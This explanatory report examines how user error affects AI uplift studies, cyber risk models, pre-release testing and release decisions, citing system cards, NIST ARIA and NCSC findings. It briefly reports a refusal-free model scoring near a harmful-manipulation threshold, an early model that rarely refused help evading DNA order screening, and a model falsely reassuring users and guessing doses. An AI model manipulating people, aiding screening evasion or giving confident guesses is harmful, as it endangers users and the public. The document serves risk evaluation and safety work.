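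Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, but those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to describe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise treats lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, as the usual barrier for untrained people.

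### Why other studies found more uplift

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Beginners worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without AI, and the beginners with AI did better than them on three.

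The models still often scored higher on their own than the beginners who used them, as in the Oxford medical trial. A model's test score can therefore overstate what beginners achieve with it, even when it helps them a great deal.

The two studies differ most in what participants had to do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants could copy an answer from a chat window into a form, but in the other study they had to produce a healthy cell culture themselves. The samples also differ. Only ten people in Zhang and colleagues' study answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI, while another 47 did programming tasks.

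In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

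Uplift counted as "material" only if the model raised at least one score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. Good instructions often did not lead to a much better plan, either because participants used them badly or because they already had enough information from the internet.

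Requiring an improvement in both comparisons reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, so the study doesn't rule out uplift in the other three areas. The scores reflect mistakes in the written plans, but nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess what mistakes participants would have made in practice.

Human uplift studies are slow and expensive, and some assessments don't include them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 risk report, calls them the most direct measure of this risk but uses automated benchmarks instead.

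### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Suppose a task has ten steps and a person has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

Small user errors compound over a multi-step task. If a task has ten steps and an assistant gives the right guidance at each step 95% of the time, an analyst who assumes people follow it perfectly would expect them to finish about 60% of the time. If people misapply one right answer in ten, their success rate at each step is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, and they finish only about 21% of the time.

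But people can retry failed steps. If someone notices half of their failures and retries each of those steps once, the chance of success at each step rises to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 94.5%. The table shows how this and other changes affect the original 35%.

| Situation | Success at each step | Success in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 90% | 35% |
| One retry, half of failures noticed | 94.5% | 57% |
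| One retry, 80% of failures noticed | 97.2% | 75% |
| One retry, all failures noticed | 99% | 90% |
| No retries, half of people at 99% and half at 81% | 90% on average | 51% |

An assistant that helps people notice and diagnose failures can therefore greatly increase how often they finish, even if its first instructions are no better. The retry figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the two attempts had what THERP calls high dependence, someone who noticed every failure would finish 57% of the time instead of 90%.

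The last row shows why an average error rate can mislead. People still get 90% of steps right on average, but half now have a 90% chance of finishing and the other half a 12% chance. The effect is much larger for difficult tasks. If everyone has a 50% chance of getting each step right, about one person in 1,000 finishes. If a tenth of people have a 95% chance at each step and the rest have a 45% chance, the average is still 50%, but 6% of people finish, nearly all of them from the skilled tenth.

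Steps also differ in difficulty. In biology, for example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats designing something on a computer and building a viable organism as separate tasks. If nine steps each have a 99% success rate and the tenth has 38%, the overall rate is again 35%. Help that made the nine easy steps certain to succeed would raise it only to 38%. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory trial, where people with AI got further through the tasks but were no more likely to finish the main series.

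### Where risk models put the attacker's mistakes

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each combines four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. For attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues took the values from historical data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Experts then estimated how the values would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

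The analyst sets the attacker's skill by choosing one of five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Mistakes during an attack lower the probability that its steps succeed, while failures during preparation lower the number of attempts. But the models have no separate factor for mistakes in using the AI. The benchmark scores come from AI working without an attacker, so the experts have to account in their estimates for attackers who ask bad questions or misread the answers.

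Allowing for user error can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and AI could raise this to 80% for someone who used it perfectly. The chance of completing the attack would rise from 3% to 33%, about a tenfold increase. If user error halved the gain at each step, each step would have a 65% chance of success and the whole attack would have a 12% chance, about a fourfold increase.

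The laboratory trial suggests that experts may not allow enough for such mistakes. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. This is only one trial, and forecasts about hacking might be more accurate.

Murray and colleagues took estimates from nine human experts for one of the nine scenarios and from a language model playing five experts for the rest. On the same scenario, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. In their models, the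 AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and did not consistently help beginners more than expert attackers.

Gupta and colleagues represent attackers' skill through their choice of participants. For most of the weapon types, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Experts then estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, and the researchers compared the averages with the success rates of known past attempts. The estimates directly reflect participants' planning mistakes, but they do not cover attackers with more training.

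### Can a developer count on attackers' mistakes?

An agent leaves the attacker fewer steps to get wrong. If it takes over eight of the ten steps in the earlier example and gets each right 98% of the time, an attacker who still has a 90% chance of getting each of the other two right will finish 69% of the time instead of 35%. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) offers some evidence that agents can help inexperienced people. It examines how a beginner learned to take part in hacking competitions and finds that an AI agent made it easier to get started.

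Errors may also become rarer with practice. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of AI training and eight weeks to work, while a determined attacker could take years. But those who used AI most were no more successful, so more time with a chatbot may not help much if the difficulty lies in hands-on skill. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than today's.

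Developers are trying to reduce user error for everyone. An assistant that asks for missing facts and makes its answers easier to follow would help a patient on warfarin, but it could also help someone planning an attack if its safeguards failed.

The most serious objection is that an uplift study that recruits only beginners could miss nearly all of the increase in successful attacks, because most of it may come from experts. If 1,000 beginners each attempt two attacks a year and succeed 1% of the time, they carry out 20 successful attacks. If 20 experts each attempt 50 and succeed 30% of the time, they carry out 300. Doubling the beginners' success rate adds 20 attacks, while raising the experts' rate to 40% adds 100. If AI also lets the experts make twice as many attempts, their total reaches 800, an increase of 500.

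Most of the risk from a health assistant comes from people who use it badly, so a developer has to test it with those people. With malicious misuse, most of the risk may instead come from the few skilled users.

### Rising attacks in late 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software, originally made for security testers, that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them.

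Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave typical attackers no new capability. But they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, attackers gained more retries and better recovery. If an attack works on one target in 1,000, someone who tries ten targets has a 1% chance of at least one success, while an agent that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance.

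The rise does not show whether beginners or experts are responsible. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected AI tools to enable a wider range of attackers to break into systems. But earlier in 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, stressed the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", The Record reported.

Attackers' use of these agents is still noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warned that this may change if future tools are built to be stealthier. It also said that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which is a more dependable protection than attackers' mistakes.

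On 1 December the NCSC reported a further advance in AI's hacking ability. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test measured what the models could do, rather than what people could do with them, but this distinction matters less when an agent can carry out most of an attack. An analyst can reasonably lower a forecast of what beginners could do in a laboratory to account for user error, because people have to do the work by hand and a failed attempt may set them back days. The reduction should be much smaller for automated cyberattacks, in which an agent can try again within seconds.

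## How could user-error estimates enter decisions to release an assistant?

Before a release, developers mostly test for catastrophic risks and grade what the assistant writes. People take part in some of these tests, but many are specialists looking for ways to cause harm. An estimate of ordinary users' errors could help a developer choose which tasks to test with people, set a limit the product must meet, compare designs, and decide how quickly to widen access. The main laws on advanced AI require little of this for a general-purpose assistant.

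### Who takes part in today's tests

Developers set formal thresholds for severe risks that they hope are rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers mostly the same risks and also includes harmful manipulation.

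Developers also test for everyday harms, but mostly without human participants. The table shows examples from Anthropic's card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Risk | Test | Who takes the human side |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Red-teaming, uplift trials and a team exercise | Experts and some non-experts |
| Harmful requests over several messages (Anthropic) | Conversations that follow a written persona and tactics | An older Claude model |
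| Covert influence campaigns (Anthropic) | A simulated campaign | Simulated targets |
| Mental health (OpenAI) | Changing conversations | Adversarial simulated users |
| False statements (OpenAI) | Cases that users flagged | Real users who noticed a problem |

The last test draws on real use, but users flag only the mistakes they notice, so the test would miss wrong answers that users believed.

A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within the range for Anthropic's second threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than real people.

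Anthropic's biology tests did involve people, and they revealed user errors. The model's answers reassured users that practical obstacles were no problem until someone challenged them, and some of its dose figures were guesses. Users who didn't know how to challenge the model caught fewer of its errors and carried the rest forward. Some of Anthropic's science fellows also found they needed expertise even to ask questions that produced useful answers. The Oxford participants had the same two difficulties, but Anthropic gives no rate for either.

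The product around the model also matters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a later exercise in which teams had significant operational problems that came from "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily from the model.

### What NIST found with ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried testing the same products with and without ordinary users. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), has three levels. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms what an application can do, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people normally use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

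The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan a trip. In the field test, people chose their own series, meal or trip and chatted until they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire, and annotators judged the conversations.

NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Each column covers a different application and task, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

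| | Trip planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test, overall | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field test, annotators' view | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field test, users' view | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The scripted test made two applications look safer than the field test did, and made the third, a meal planner, look much riskier. The meal planner's script may explain its score, because few people would make the scripted user's requests: hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, then "the more raw, the better". Since the two tests differed in both directions, a developer cannot correct scripted results by adding a fixed allowance for user behaviour.

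Users of the trip and meal planners saw less risk than the annotators did. Some users may have missed mistakes, though the two groups answered different questions. The spoiler test gives a more specific hint that users missed mistakes, because their answers about whether they had seen spoilers produced a risk score of 0.0, while annotators' judgements on broken rules produced 3.26. But withholding harmless information also broke the rules, and a user would not report that as a spoiler.

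An analyst could calculate a real human error probability from ARIA's data by taking the field-test conversations in which annotators found forbidden content and finding the share in which the user reported none. This would require reliable annotations, but in 111 of 964 initial judgements the annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a rule.

ARIA's scores are not probabilities, so they cannot go into an event tree. Users also say in the questionnaire how likely they are to cook the recommended meal, not whether they cooked it. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty. ARIA is not a certification scheme, but GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later versions will let agencies and industries fit the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

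### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an estimate of user error. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, must estimate and evaluate the risks of such misuse. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias.

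The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A general-purpose assistant is not automatically high-risk. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a code of practice. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, so widespread user error could qualify in principle.

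California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Thousands of injuries to a health assistant's users would not meet that definition if they happened one at a time. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

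Medical-device law covers individual injuries, but whether software counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells an assistant to diagnose illness may have to run the FDA's validation tests with representative users, while a company that sells a general-purpose assistant usually doesn't, even if a user asks both assistants the same medical question.

### Which tasks need a human trial

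A developer can't test every task with people, but a rough estimate can show where a trial would change the decision. In the health example, between 23% and 76% of dangerous consultations ended in an unsafe decision, depending on the inputs. The table applies that range to each kind of question, assuming the developer will accept at most 2,500 unsafe decisions of each kind per million consultations.

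| Kind of question | Dangerous consultations | Unsafe decisions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 3,000 | 690 to 2,280 | Acceptable across the range |
| Choosing or taking a medicine | 5,000 | 1,150 to 3,800 | Run a trial |
| New symptoms | 12,000 | 2,760 to 9,120 | Redesign first |

The trial should cover medicines, where the present design could pass or fail. New symptoms are the most dangerous category, but the developer would learn little from testing the design on them, because it fails there even on the favourable assumptions.

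This works only if the ranges reflect the actual uncertainty. The number of dangerous consultations is also uncertain, and if it were twice as high, general questions would need a trial too.

### A limit for the person and the assistant together

Current thresholds mostly apply to the model itself. Anthropic, for example, treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable. A limit for user error would instead apply to what people do with the assistant.

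*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to human oversight, judging it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm rather than by whether a person was present. Its most demanding standard is synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. That is too strict for a public health assistant, which could be worth having even if it did better alone than with its users, as long as they did better with it than without it.

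A more practical rule is that people with the assistant must do no worse than people using whatever they use now. The developer has to state how much worse would count as failing. In the Oxford trial, the assistants made no measurable difference to the level of care people chose, but with 600 answers in each group, even identical results would be consistent with a true difference of nearly six percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 4,700 answers in each group.

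An average can also hide poor results for one group. Under a limit of 45%, the customer-service agent in Seshadri and colleagues' study would have passed with speakers of Standard American English and failed with speakers of African American English. If the first group had been large enough, the average would also have passed. The developer therefore has to apply the limit to each main group, which requires a larger trial.

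The developer also has to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always choose one that the product meets. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not make clear in its biology assessment what higher score would have crossed its next threshold.

### Choosing between designs

Uncertainty about how many consultations are dangerous matters less when a developer compares two designs, and even small design changes can reduce harm. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the standing instructions it receives on Claude's website. The instructions cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 5.3% to 0.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from zero to 0.34%.

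Those figures describe the model's behaviour rather than users' behaviour, but they show how differently the same model can behave in two products. A trial of user error should therefore use the finished product.

Suppose half of users fail to use a right answer, and a designer thinks that putting the main advice first would cut this to 40%. A trial with about 390 people per design would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. At the £2.25 the Oxford researchers paid each participant, payments would total about £1,800. The trial should also measure how often users accept wrong answers, since a clearer layout may make wrong answers more persuasive too. Assessors can then use the event tree to check whether the gain outweighs the loss.

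### Updating the estimate during a staged release

A developer can give an assistant to a small group first and use the results to decide whether to release it more widely. Companies already stage some releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces immediate access for a limited set of organisations and access for paying users over the following days. That interval is too short to learn whether people acted safely on health advice, and employees of selected organisations may not resemble the public.

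Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate with new data. For an error rate, the simplest version treats the earlier estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases:

new estimate = (earlier errors + new errors) / (earlier cases + new cases)

The health estimate was based on the assumption that users fail to act on half of the right answers they receive. That figure comes from a somewhat different task, so the developer gives it a low weight by counting it as 20 errors in 40 cases. In the first stage of the release, the developer follows up 200 users who received a right answer to a dangerous question and finds that 60 did not act on it. The new estimate is (20 + 60) / (40 + 200), or 33%, and the plausible range narrows from 35–65% to 27–39%.

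Putting 33% into the event tree lowers the total from 11,340 unsafe decisions per million consultations to about 9,100. The result depends on the weight given to the earlier evidence:

| Earlier evidence counts as | New estimate | Unsafe decisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 30% | 8,700 |
| 40 cases | 33% | 9,100 |
| 400 cases | 43% | 10,500 |

The developer should therefore set both the weight and the decision rule in advance. If its rule had been to widen access only when the whole range lay below 40%, it could now do so.

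Missing replies could reverse that decision. If the developer contacted 500 people and 200 answered, the other 300 may have done worse. If half of those 300 lost the right answer, the rate among all 500 would be (60 + 150) / 500, or 42%.

Collecting the data during the staged release also puts users at risk. On the original estimate, finding 200 such cases would take about 15,000 consultations, in which about 170 people would make unsafe decisions. Many of them would have done so without the assistant too, but a trial with written scenarios puts nobody at risk. It makes sense to run the trial first and use the staged release to check whether its results hold for real patients.

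### Three weeks to test a model

Developers release models so often that a long trial could be out of date before it ends. The laboratory trial of beginners in biology took eight weeks, and Anthropic made four releases in ten weeks in 2026: Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

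Outside testers already work to tight schedules. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days to test its capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of biological risks that began on 26 October, 22 days before the release. Updated launch candidates arrived on 6 November, so a trial that started on the first day would have finished on a different version.

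A short test can still change a product. SecureBio found that an early version from OpenAI, with its external filters turned off, rarely refused requests about evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

Developers also don't need to repeat every measurement. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The same reasoning could apply to user error. A developer could measure once a year whether patients know that warfarin matters, since this probably changes little from one model to the next. But it needs to test with each new model whether patients notice a warning, because that depends on how the model writes. A few hundred people can do an online test within days if the developer keeps a panel of volunteers ready. Reusing earlier results works less well for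 agents, because a new model may take actions that no earlier test covered.

### Reading people's conversations

Users describe illnesses, debts and family quarrels in their conversations with assistants, and they may not expect anyone to study the logs. Developers can partly protect users' privacy. To test its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sampled real conversations and had a language model grade them, using an aggregation method meant to preserve privacy. A developer could count dangerous health questions the same way.

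But the grader's mistakes would distort the count. Suppose 20,000 of a million consultations are dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 67,000 consultations, of which 49,000 would be false alarms. The developer could correct for this by having people check a sample of consultations from users who consent.

The developer would still have to ask users what they left out and what they did next. A panel of consenting users provides better data than a secret study of everyone's chats, though volunteers may be more careful than other users.

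### Does a number make the decision look more certain than it is?

A developer could release an assistant only if the estimated number of unsafe user decisions falls below a fixed limit, but this gives the developer a reason to choose favourable inputs. Changing the assumed share of dangerous consultations from 2% to 1%, for example, halves the estimate without making anyone safer.

Release decisions already rest on uncertain judgements. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. If a developer publishes the inputs to an estimate, outsiders can at least find the questionable ones and recalculate. The developer could publish each input's plausible range and source, and have someone with no stake in the launch choose the values that nobody has measured. If the decision changes within those ranges, the developer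 needs more data.

### Who pays for the users' mistakes?

A company could cite a high rate of user error to avoid responsibility, and there is a precedent for this in road safety. Kahn and colleagues quote a transport researcher's complaint that American agencies and news outlets often attribute 94% of crashes solely to human error, which implies that nobody else could have prevented them. Gaube and colleagues see a related danger in AI oversight, where a badly designed system can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

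A limit on the combined result reduces this incentive, because the developer fails the test whether the assistant or the user made the mistake. The developer could still try to pass by using its terms of service to exclude difficult users from the test, but not where it has to account for foreseeable misuse.

Tesla's Autopilot shows the strength and limits of this approach. After the US regulator linked fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers, Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023. Its software update made alerts more prominent, added checks and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and Kahn and colleagues found it unclear how well the changes worked. Four months after the recall, the regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.
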